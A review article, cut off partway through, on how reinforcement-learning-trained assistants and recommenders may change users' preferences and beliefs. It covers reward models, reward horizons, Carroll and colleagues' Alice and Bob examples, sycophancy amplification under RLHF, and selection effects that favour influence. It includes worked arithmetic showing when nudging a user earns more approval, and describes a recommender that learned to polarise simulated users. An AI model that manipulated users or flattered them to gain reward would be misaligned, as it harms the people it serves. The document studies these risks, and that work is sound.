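# Preference shaping and user adaptation in assistants trained by reinforcement learning

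## How an assistant is trained on reward, and how its user can change

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, which its developer has trained further so that its replies earn high ratings. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the program makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the training software adjusts the program to make high-scoring attempts more common. When the scores come from the assistant's users, they can rise because the replies have improved or because the users have changed and now rate the same replies more highly.

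Preference shaping is a change in what a user wants or chooses that the assistant causes, whether or not anyone intended it. User adaptation is the way users adjust their own habits as they learn which phrasings get good answers and when to double-check. Discussions of preference shaping often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that training rewards a system for influencing users, that the system is able to influence them, and that real users have been influenced. A mathematical proof can settle the first claim without showing whether the third is true.

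### Policy, reward and reward model

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. The assistant could respond to any message from Alice in many ways, such as with a recipe, a warning, a question or a burger order, and each response has some probability. The assistant's policy is the rule that fixes those probabilities in every situation. This rule is encoded in the model's numerical weights rather than written by a person, and training changes it by changing the weights.

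The reward is the number that training tries to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers have the model respond to a prompt, rate the responses using a set of reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The model does not need to represent the reward for this to work. If soothing replies to people like Alice score higher than stern ones, the model becomes more likely to give soothing replies, much as breeding only the tamest foxes produces tame foxes.

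Rating every attempt by hand would be slow, so developers usually train a second model to do it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. For the middle step, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, an annotator sees a query $x$ with two candidate answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks one. The usual statistical model of such picks, known as Bradley–Terry, ties them to scores:

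$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. Annotators are equally likely to pick either of two answers with equal scores, and they pick an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Once the scores fit the recorded picks, the reward model can predict how people would rate an answer that no one has rated.

The reward score remains a prediction. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, where further training on the score stops improving what the score was meant to measure. Reward hacking is the general term for raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Lambert also notes that learning from human preferences is now only one part of the later stages of training. Another part rewards correct answers that a program can check,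 such as sums, regardless of whether anyone likes them. The risk that an assistant learns to influence its user's preferences arises mainly in the part where approval is the reward.

Approval can come from paid annotators or from users. An annotator judges an answer to somebody else's question and moves on. A user such as Alice comes back the next day, and yesterday's replies influence how she rates today's. Companies still have good reasons to want her ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list three: user feedback is free, it matches the company's commercial interest in satisfaction and usage, and it could help fit the assistant to each person. But user feedback is cruder than annotator data, because it is generally a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply rather than a comparison between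 two.

Teams that have tried both reward models and direct user signals disagree about which is easier to game. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a deployed recommender system, argues that reward models invite reward hacking and that direct user signals mitigate it. In its live test, direct signals raised watch time by 0.610%, against 0.537% for the reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot, takes nearly the opposite view, that models predicting user signals such as the thumbs-up are unsuitable as a direct training target. The chatbot's users often skipped the thumbs-up after an early clarifying question and tended to give it at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are most common. A policy trained to maximize such a score would ask fewer questions and flatter more. *CharacterFlywheel* seems more convincing, at least for assistants,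 because the recommender was judged on watch time, which is itself a record of user behavior and would also rise if the system hooked people.

### How far ahead the reward counts

In the usual notation, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected sum

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the reply or action, $s_{t+1}$ the situation that follows, and $R$ the reward. $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. With $H=1$ only the reaction to the next reply matters, so a warning that irritates Alice today and that she is grateful for in the spring goes down as an irritation. A longer horizon might cover the whole conversation, or weeks of use.

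A short horizon can prevent some kinds of harmful influence and encourage others. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that a recommender cannot get anyone addicted in a single step, while a capable system that optimises over many steps could do so gradually. Carroll, Foote and colleagues find that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives a slow campaign of influence time to become worthwhile. It also makes later damage count in what the system optimises. Their example is clickbait, which wins the next click but wears away trust, so only a system with a longer horizon has any reason to avoid it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the flattering GPT‑4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 to too much focus on short-term feedback.

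### Three routes to influence

Most commonly, feedback from earlier users shapes how an assistant treats a new one. Williams and colleagues describe a loop in which a developer collects conversations with the latest version of the assistant, along with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trains on them, and repeats the process with the new version. If reassurance about diet pleased thousands of people before Alice, the assistant will be reassuring from her first day. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes training directly on users' conversations and their long-term histories, and predicts major gains from a deployed model that updates continually. Such updates would greatly shorten the time between a user's feedback and its effect on the assistant.

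Selection can favor longer-term effects than any single training step does. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a toy news recommender and added an outer layer of training, which periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best fifth. With this layer, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. Interests could drift in the toy world by design, so the experiment shows that outer selection can amplify drift but does not measure how much drift real recommenders cause. Still, a company that compares candidate assistants on a month of usage figures and releases the best performer is doing something similar to that outer layer, even if each candidate learned from single replies.

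An assistant can also drift without being retrained. A policy takes the conversation so far as its input, so the same weights produce different replies once Alice has thanked the assistant for telling her not to worry. Memory carries the effect into later conversations. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that treats the user's next message as a weak reward: words such as "redo" count as −1, words such as "thanks" add up to +1, and the system reduces the score when the message has little to do with the previous one. If the score is above a running baseline for that user, the system moves the user's stored profile towards the remembered preferences it used in the reply. If the score is below the baseline, it moves the profile away from them. So if Alice says thanks for a burger suggestion, her profile shifts towards burgers. At this point only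 the assistant has drifted. Influence begins if Alice starts to eat or want more burgers because she now sees them more often. OpenAI reported that user memory had in some cases made sycophancy (agreement or flattery beyond what good judgement supports) worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

Planning is the route that gets the most attention. A system that plans would have some model of how Alice responds over weeks, and would choose today's reply for its effect on her next month. It might gradually reduce her worries about her health because she will be easier to satisfy without them. Planning requires the model to have an intention, but only in the limited sense used by Carroll, Chan and colleagues, which is that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about minds or moral status. The other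 two routes, selection on earlier users and adjustment to the present one, require no intention from the model or its designers.

This distinction is blurry in practice. Training over whole conversations can give a policy habits that unfold over several turns and look planned, even though the assistant does no planning when it replies. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a test that changes how the system's actions affect the person and checks whether the system adapts to keep its influence. They also stress that a system may have an incentive to influence people but never act on it because it lacks the data, training or capacity.

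### What can change in a user

Suppose that after three months Alice's behaviour has changed, and she now orders fast food twice a week through the assistant. Her beliefs have changed if she now thinks fast food does her less harm than she did before. Her confidence is how sure she is of such a belief, or of her own ability to judge a meal. It can rise even if the belief stays the same and her accuracy does not improve. Her preferences have changed if she would now choose fast food given the same information and options she had at the start.

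The order history alone is not enough to distinguish these. Perhaps the assistant lists burgers first and Alice is tired, or perhaps she learned that a nearby place grills its food. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) trace much of the dissatisfaction with online platforms to the mistake of inferring what users want from what they do, even though many users seem to regret the time they spend there. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a pre-registered randomised experiment on Twitter in which the platform's engagement-based ranking selected political tweets that users did not prefer.

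Totals over many users can also mislead, a problem Krueger and colleagues make precise. A recommender's audience can look different because individuals' interests have changed, or because inflammatory content has driven moderate users away and kept the rest, which can happen without any individual changing.

To show that a system changed people's preferences, a researcher has to hold information and options fixed, follow the same people over time, and compare them with similar people who did not use the system, since tastes also change without it. Beliefs are easier to measure because researchers can ask about them before and after a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses belief shift as a measurable near-term effect of manipulation, and cites earlier work in which assistants with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. A short-term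 shift in belief is still different from a lasting change in what someone wants. Much of the theory ignores these distinctions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues combine preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state", which keeps the mathematics manageable but lets theorists prove results about influence without specifying which of the three changes.

### Predictability and Russell's claim

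A user is predictable to the extent that someone who knows the past can forecast the user's next action. One measure is the share of forecasts that are correct. Another is entropy, $-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the probability of each possible next action given the past. If Alice is equally likely to do any of four things, the entropy is 2 bits. If she does one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, it is about 0.24 bits. Forecasts can improve because the forecaster got better or because the user's behavior got simpler, and accuracy alone does not show which.

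In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of the idea that machines might simplify their users. He wrote that social media algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell argued that the best way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply show people what they like, because a more predictable user can be fed items they are likely to click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and linked this to the resurgence of fascism. He repeated the argument in his Reith Lectures on BBC radio, which the New Statesman (2021) reviewed.

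Russell's claim went well beyond the evidence as a description of what had already happened. In a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the questioner accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. The questioner argued that making people more predictable is hard, that noise would probably hide any gain from it, and that showing people what they already like would gain much more. An algorithm might introduce someone to a new video channel and then predict the follow-up clicks quite well without changing the person's preferences. One reply pointed out that Facebook had at least experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, using a method that seemed to involve some planning ahead. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”,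 and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) described the evidence for filter bubbles and rabbit holes, which are related ideas, as mixed. Russell described a clear mechanism, but there is little direct proof that content recommenders work this way, so his claim is best read as a hypothesis.

Later writers applied this concern to assistants. Krueger and colleagues noted in 2020 that the same issue can arise wherever training uses human feedback, because changing people's preferences is one way to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, gave the most concrete example, in which a user named Alice asks an assistant for help eating well. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might get more reward from soothing her worries than from endlessly encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content to eat burgers,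 an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

A recommender has to predict the next click, so it benefits from predictable users. An assistant trained on approval benefits from users who are easy to please. These properties differ, since a user who dislikes every reply is perfectly predictable but gives the assistant no reward. A user who approves of everything has both properties, which may be why people link the two ideas. But a finding that people become more predictable as they use an assistant would not show that the reward had caused the change. An assistant could also make people much easier to please without making the rest of their behavior any easier to predict.

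## Theory: when changing the user earns more reward

An invented example shows when an assistant gains by changing its user. A user with varied tastes approves 60% of the assistant's replies. A user with narrowed tastes, who is happy with the same kind of content every time, approves 90%. The assistant can also send a varied user a nudge, which is a reply that promotes that kind of content. The user approves only 40% of nudges, but half of all nudges permanently narrow the user's tastes. Each approval earns the assistant one point.

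Over $H$ turns, an assistant that never nudges earns $0.6H$ on average. An assistant that nudges on the first turn, and then serves whichever user it has, earns

$$0.4+(H-1)(0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.6)=0.4+0.75(H-1)$$

Over two turns, nudging earns an average of 1.15 approvals, compared with 1.2 without it. Nudging earns more over three turns (1.9 versus 1.8) and over five (3.4 versus 3.0). The nudge lowers approvals by 0.2 once and raises them by 0.15 on every later turn, so it increases the total when at least two turns follow. If the assistant could tell when a nudge had failed and tried again while at least three turns were left, its average total over five turns would rise from 3.4 to 3.55.

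### Easy to please and easy to predict

A successful nudge also makes this user more predictable. The entropy of approval falls from 0.97 bits at a 60% approval rate to 0.47 bits at 90%. For an assistant trained on approval, though, any gain in predictability is a by-product. A user who approves only 10% of replies is just as predictable, but if the nudge produced that user instead, nudging first would earn 1.8 points over five turns, against 3.0 for leaving the user alone. The fall in entropy therefore does not by itself support Russell's claim that algorithms benefit from predictable users.

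An assistant can raise a user's approval rate without making the user more predictable. Approval is hardest to predict at 50%, so raising a fussy user's rate from 20% to 50% makes that user less predictable (entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1). The user becomes more predictable than at the start only if the rate passes 80%.

A recommender rewarded for predicting clicks accurately, like the one Krueger and colleagues begin with, earns more reward when its users are more predictable. A user who clicks 10% of the time earns it as much reward as one who clicks 90% of the time. An assistant rewarded for approval can also benefit from predictable users if its main difficulty is guessing what they want. Suppose a user with varied tastes rejects 40% of replies because the assistant cannot tell which taste matters most that day. Narrowing the user's tastes would remove the guesswork. It would not help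 if the user rejects replies because they are wrong or badly written.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a model in which satisfaction and predictability do rise together. They represent a person's tastes at time $t$ as an arrow $p_t$ of length one and each item as another such arrow, $q$. The rating is $p_t^\top q$, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. After the person consumes item $q_t$, the tastes shift to

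$$\tilde p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t$$

and the model rescales the result to length one. The step size $\eta_t$ sets how far a single item can move someone. A liked item pulls the person's tastes towards it and a disliked item pushes them away. A recommender can therefore pick anything the person likes even slightly and repeat it, and the rating will climb towards its maximum. Dean and Morgenstern call maximising ratings in this setting "almost trivial". The recommender needs no plan to change anyone, and the person ends up both delighted and completely predictable. All of this depends on the assumption that liking feeds on itself. Dean and Morgenstern also cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, and boredom would push the other way.

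### Judging one action with two sets of preferences

The nudging example counted every approval equally, including those from a user whose tastes the assistant had narrowed. Carroll and colleagues, whose paper introduced Alice and her burgers, built a formal model that leaves open whose approval should count. They call it a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, and write it as

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

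- $S$ is the set of possible situations outside the user's head, such as the conversation so far.
- $\Theta$ is the set of the user's possible cognitive states. One such state, $\theta$, covers everything inside the user that affects how he or she rates things.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the assistant.
- $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ is the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the assistant's action. Influence enters here, because $a_t$ can affect $\theta_{t+1}$.
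- $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the rating that a user in state $\theta$ gives to a step that starts in $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and ends in $s_{t+1}$.

An ordinary decision process has one reward function $R$, but this one has a reward function for each cognitive state. Each function assigns a reward to every possible step, including steps that happen while the user is in a different state. In the nudging example, $\Theta$ has two members, varied and narrowed, and $T$ includes the 50% chance of moving from one to the other.

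Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a user called Bob. A system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which he believes for as long as the system keeps showing them. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100, and he would want the system to withhold them even if he became a believer. As a believer, he rates seeing them at 100 and not seeing them at −100. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

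Carroll and colleagues argue that making Bob's cognitive state an input to a single reward function does not resolve the ambiguity. If the function rates each situation by the preferences Bob has at that moment, it assumes without argument that those are the preferences that should count. Otherwise, the question of which preferences should count remains open.

Their definition of influence uses a policy of inaction as its baseline, under which the user's cognitive state evolves as it would have without the system. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it makes the user's cognitive state evolve differently from that baseline. This is broader than the everyday meaning of "incentive", because an objective that rewarded only acting at random would count if the random actions happened to change people.

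Carroll and colleagues also prove a general version of the nudging arithmetic. The theorem covers cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and an irreversible change, and it assumes that the user rates each step with the preferences they have at that moment. If the long-run average rating after the change beats the best average available without it, influence is optimal once the horizon is long enough, because changing the user takes a fixed number of steps while the advantage keeps accumulating. The nudging example includes chance, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but the reasoning is the same. When the benefit wears off, influence can become optimal as the horizon grows and then stop being optimal as it grows further. They construct a case in which influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

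### Eight notions of alignment

A designer who accepts that users change still has to choose what the assistant should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives and work out the best policy under each for a set of small examples. These include Bob's case and the earlier case of a reader offered clickbait. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves a man named Derek whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would be miserable as one, rating his life at −10 per step.

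| Notion | Whose ratings count | Makes Bob a believer? | Pushes Derek into poetry? | Serves clickbait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Yes | No | On the last step only |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Yes | Yes | No |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as he or she would have become without the assistant | No | Yes | Yes |
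| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with influence forbidden | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The user at each moment, looking one step ahead | No | Yes | Yes |
| Privileged reward | A version of the user that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user | No | No | No |

Real-time reward scores each moment by the user's preferences at that moment, which seems sensible because the user is the one living through it. Recommenders trained on total clicks use it implicitly, because each click comes from the user as they are at the time. Over three steps, real-time reward gives the system 100 points for making Bob a believer (−100, then 100, then 100) and 30 for leaving him alone.

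Final reward judges the assistant's actions by the user's preferences at the end, on the grounds that people usually judge better in hindsight. This gives the assistant even more freedom to influence the user, because the user's earlier objections don't count. Showing Bob conspiracy material is optimal even with a horizon of one step, because he is already a believer when he gives his rating. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the standard training of language models, in which people compare finished answers. They suggest that flattery and hiding information can be understood as ways to win over the person making that final judgment.

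Initial reward instead scores the assistant by what the user wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot for a man named Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on a fixed model of his early ratings would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. Retraining might not help, because a user whose preferences the chatbot has kept from changing may express the same ones again. Initial reward can also lead the assistant to change people's preferences, as when satisfying Derek's ambition makes him hate having satisfied it.

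The natural shifts version rates each step by the preferences the user would have had by then without the assistant. It allows for ordinary growth but gives no credit for helping someone grow more than that, and Derek still ends up writing poems. Myopic reward sets the horizon to one step, which, as explained earlier, prevents gradual influence over many steps but not clickbait. It also gives up the benefits of planning further ahead. A privileged reward avoids these problems if the designer has picked the right version of the user to obey. That choice is hard, and if the designer picks the ambitious Derek, the assistant will still make him unhappy.

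The other two objectives are safe in all three cases because they lead the system to do nothing or, in the reader's case, to keep showing ordinary news. Constrained real-time reward allows only policies under which the user's cognitive states evolve exactly as they would have anyway. A tutor or therapist that met this condition would be useless, because its job is to change people.

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") does permit influence, but only if every version of the user would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction:

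$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of inaction. Among the policies that pass, the designer looks for one where any other passing policy that is better for one version of the user is worse for another. This approach is the most attractive of the eight because it can allow a good tutor. But a single version of the user who objects can block a policy, and inaction may be the only policy left.

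A ninth formula would probably not help. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana does not want the nudge, but energised Diana wants it even for times when she is tired. The ratings and probabilities are identical to those in Bob's case. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike.

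Defenders of real-time reward can dispute the numbers. If Bob truly dreads becoming a believer, his −100 should grow with the time he would spend as one, and then influencing him would never earn more reward. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could raise his ratings in return, and the two selves could go on like this forever. They are right that this resolves nothing, but it shows how much the examples depend on adding one self's ratings to another's, and there is no agreed way to do that.

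### When shaping preferences is the goal

So far the assistant has changed people to earn approval. In *Influencing Bandits*, Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024) study a recommender whose stated goal is to change them. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the payoffs. Here there are two items and two types of user, and each type prefers the item with its own number. The system wants as many type 1 users as possible. It sees each arriving user's type and recommends an item. A user of type $i$ likes item $j$ with probability $b_{ij}$.

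Every reaction shifts the mix of later users. If the user likes the recommended item, the population gains one unit of the type that prefers that item. If the user dislikes it, the population gains one unit of the other type. Recommending item 1 to a type 1 user therefore adds to type 1 with probability $b_{11}$. Recommending item 2 adds to type 1 whenever the user dislikes it, which has probability $1-b_{12}$. The best policy shows type 1 users their preferred item only if

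$$b_{11}>1-b_{12}$$

and otherwise shows them the item they like less. Similarly, it shows type 2 users their own preferred item only if $1-b_{22}>b_{21}$, that is, only if they are likelier to be put off their own item than to like the rival one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that type 1 users like item 1 50% of the time and item 2 30% of the time, while type 2 users like item 1 60% of the time and item 2 90% of the time. The best shaping policy then gives all users the item they like less. Type 1 users see item 2 and usually react against it, while type 2 users see item 1 and often like it. By Nadkarni and colleagues' long-run formula, type 1 users end up as 67% of the population, compared with 17% if the system gave everyone their favourite.

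With these figures, users also like only 40% of what the shaping policy recommends, compared with 83% when they get their favourites. An assistant trained on approval would therefore have no reason to adopt the policy, and users' ratings would probably expose a company that adopted it deliberately. The model also tracks only the mix of arriving users, so the share of type 1 could rise without any individual changing. But it shows that a system can shape preferences without pandering to them, so checking whether an assistant gives people what they like would miss some deliberate shaping.

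### Sycophancy as a covariance

Sycophancy can earn reward with no change in the user at all. The user already holds a false belief, and a reply that endorses it scores well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes such replies more common. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-model recipe described earlier.)

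Take a prompt $x$ that reveals a false belief, and let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training starts from a policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $r$ is the learned reward. The KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and a larger $\beta$ makes moving cheaper, so $\beta$ stands for the pressure of training. This problem has a known solution. Each reply's old probability gets multiplied by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, and the results are divided by $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]$ so that they add up to one. The new rate of endorsement is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the old rate gives

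$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(A,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ is positive, sycophancy grows exactly when endorsing the user's belief covaries with the exponentiated reward. Under light training pressure $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the change is roughly

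$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$$

where $p$ is the old rate of endorsement and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards for endorsing and correcting. For example, suppose that a model endorses a false belief 30% of the time and that every endorsing reply scores one point more than every correcting one. Training with $\beta=1$ raises the rate to 54%, and with $\beta=2$ to 76%. A model that endorsed the belief only 1% of the time would still be below 3% at $\beta=1$. Training amplifies sycophancy most where the model was wavering.

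Under heavier optimization pressure, average reward is a poor predictor of whether sycophancy will rise, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards. A few endorsing replies with very high rewards can raise sycophancy even if endorsing replies earn less reward on average.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in reward to how people choose between endorsing and correcting replies. They measure these choices in log-odds, the logarithm of the endorsing reply's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. If the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, endorsing replies earn more reward on average when the average log-odds are positive. Endorsing replies can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but in the tenth the correction is excellent and they lose 99% of the time. The average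 log-odds are then slightly negative, so correcting replies earn more reward on average.

They also conjecture, but did not test, that the tilt is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake. If they are right, this counts against training on user feedback, where the rater is nearly always the person who asked.

To measure how often reward models favour endorsing a user's wrong belief, they added such a belief to factual questions. They generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. Endorsement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correction scored higher on most of them. They then had a model draw several replies to each prompt and return the one with the highest score. Drawing more replies made the model more sycophantic on prompts where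 the reward favoured endorsement and less sycophantic on the rest, so the covariance account predicts the direction of change well. Because the replies were deliberately generated to endorse or correct, the 30–40% figure describes these reward models on these questions and does not estimate how often a deployed assistant flatters people.

The same mathematics yields a correction. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the fully trained one that endorses false beliefs no more often than the base model did. Training finds it if the reward becomes

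$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\,A(x,y),\qquad \lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

on prompts that contain a false belief, and stays the same on all others. Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's endorsing and correcting replies. In the 30% example the penalty comes to exactly one point, which cancels the advantage of endorsing, and the rate stays at 30%.

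The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but does not remove what the base model already had. It also requires software that can recognise both a false belief and a reply that endorses it, and a policy under training may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty without training a model on it, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when selecting among replies. The penalty would also do little for Alice, because wanting a burger is not a false belief and so the assistant would not be penalised for ordering her one.

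### Can training on single replies reward influence?

Nudging earns more reward overall only if training counts later turns. If an assistant learns from ratings of single replies, a nudge earns 0.4 and an ordinary reply earns 0.6, so training should make nudges rarer. On this view, an assistant trained one reply at a time might flatter people, but it would have no incentive to accept a lower rating now in order to change them.

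Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in a very simple setting. A learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so constant defection earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation earns 0. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should defect. Cooperation corresponds to the nudge, because the learner gives up some reward now to improve its situation later.

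Ordinary training almost always produced defectors. Krueger and colleagues then added the outer layer of selection from their toy news recommender, and many learners cooperated, although each still learned only from immediate reward. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer layer to copy.

Suppose a company tests two assistants, one that never nudges the user and one that nudges on the first turn, and keeps the one that collects more approvals over three-turn conversations. The nudging version wins, averaging 1.9 approvals per conversation to the other's 1.8, even though no training step rewarded a nudge. About 550 conversations per version are enough to distinguish this gap from noise at two standard errors. An effect a tenth as large would take about 55,000, which is still a small test for a popular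 assistant.

Cooperation can also arise without selection over longer periods. The outer layer produced it even when acting after every step, when it could not have been optimizing over a longer period than the learners were. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation: a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it is now receiving the benefit. They also found cooperation with no outer layer, using Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. Although it gave no weight to future reward, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

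Feedback logs could mislead an assistant's training in the same way. Suppose that users whose tastes have narrowed approve 90% of further narrow replies, while varied users approve 40%. If more than 40% of the people who receive narrow replies already have narrowed tastes, these replies average over 60% approval in the logs and look better than ordinary ones. Training on single ratings would then favour the replies that narrowed users' tastes. A reward model that used each user's history could avoid the error, because it would predict low approval of narrow replies from varied users.

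The learners were tiny and the environments artificial, so applying these results to real assistants is an inference. A company also cannot select for a nudging habit unless at least one of its candidates has it. In the toy recommender, only systems above 60% accuracy caused extra drift for their level of performance when the outer layer was present. The experiments do show that a learner trained on immediate reward can end up sacrificing reward now for a benefit later. Whether it does depends on how the developer compares versions and gathers data, as well as on the reward's time horizon.

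### How easily people change

Each of the models in which the user changes assumes a rule for how that change happens. Krueger and colleagues built user drift into their toy recommender. Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant's designer knows exactly how users' cognitive states respond to every action. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing what to maximise stays hard even with perfect knowledge. They are right about the choice of objective, but their argument doesn't establish whether a given assistant could earn more reward by influencing a given person.

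The step size in Dean and Morgenstern's model, which they assume rather than measure, shows how much such choices affect the results. If a person's rating for an item starts at 0.5 and the system recommends that item ten times, the rating climbs to 0.83 with a step size of 0.1 but only to 0.54 with a step size of 0.01. The theorem holds in both cases and the person eventually ends up at the same place, but the change is much slower with the smaller step size.

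The nudging example is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Over five turns, nudging earns more approvals than not nudging only if it succeeds more than about 17% of the time. A nudge that worked 2% of the time would need a horizon of at least 35 turns. The example also assumed that the user's tastes stay narrowed. If they stayed narrowed for only one turn, each nudge would lose 0.2 approvals and gain back 0.15, so nudging would reduce total approvals over any horizon.

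## Experiments with simulated users

A simulated user is a program that plays the part of a person, so researchers can train a system on thousands of interactions without exposing real people to it. Theory shows that a system can earn more reward by influencing its users. With simulated users, researchers can check whether an ordinary training method finds such strategies by trial and error. But the researchers write the rules for how the simulated user reacts, including how easily it changes.

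### A recommender that learned to polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes an experiment in training a recommender of political posts. Each simulated user is defined by its probabilities of clicking on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing post. A "strong left" user starts at 40%, 10% and 10%. The other four are a moderate left-winger, a centrist and two right-wingers who mirror the left-wing pair. The recommender shows a user 30 posts, one at a time, and earns a point for each click. Its only inputs are how many posts of each kind it has shown and how many the user has clicked.

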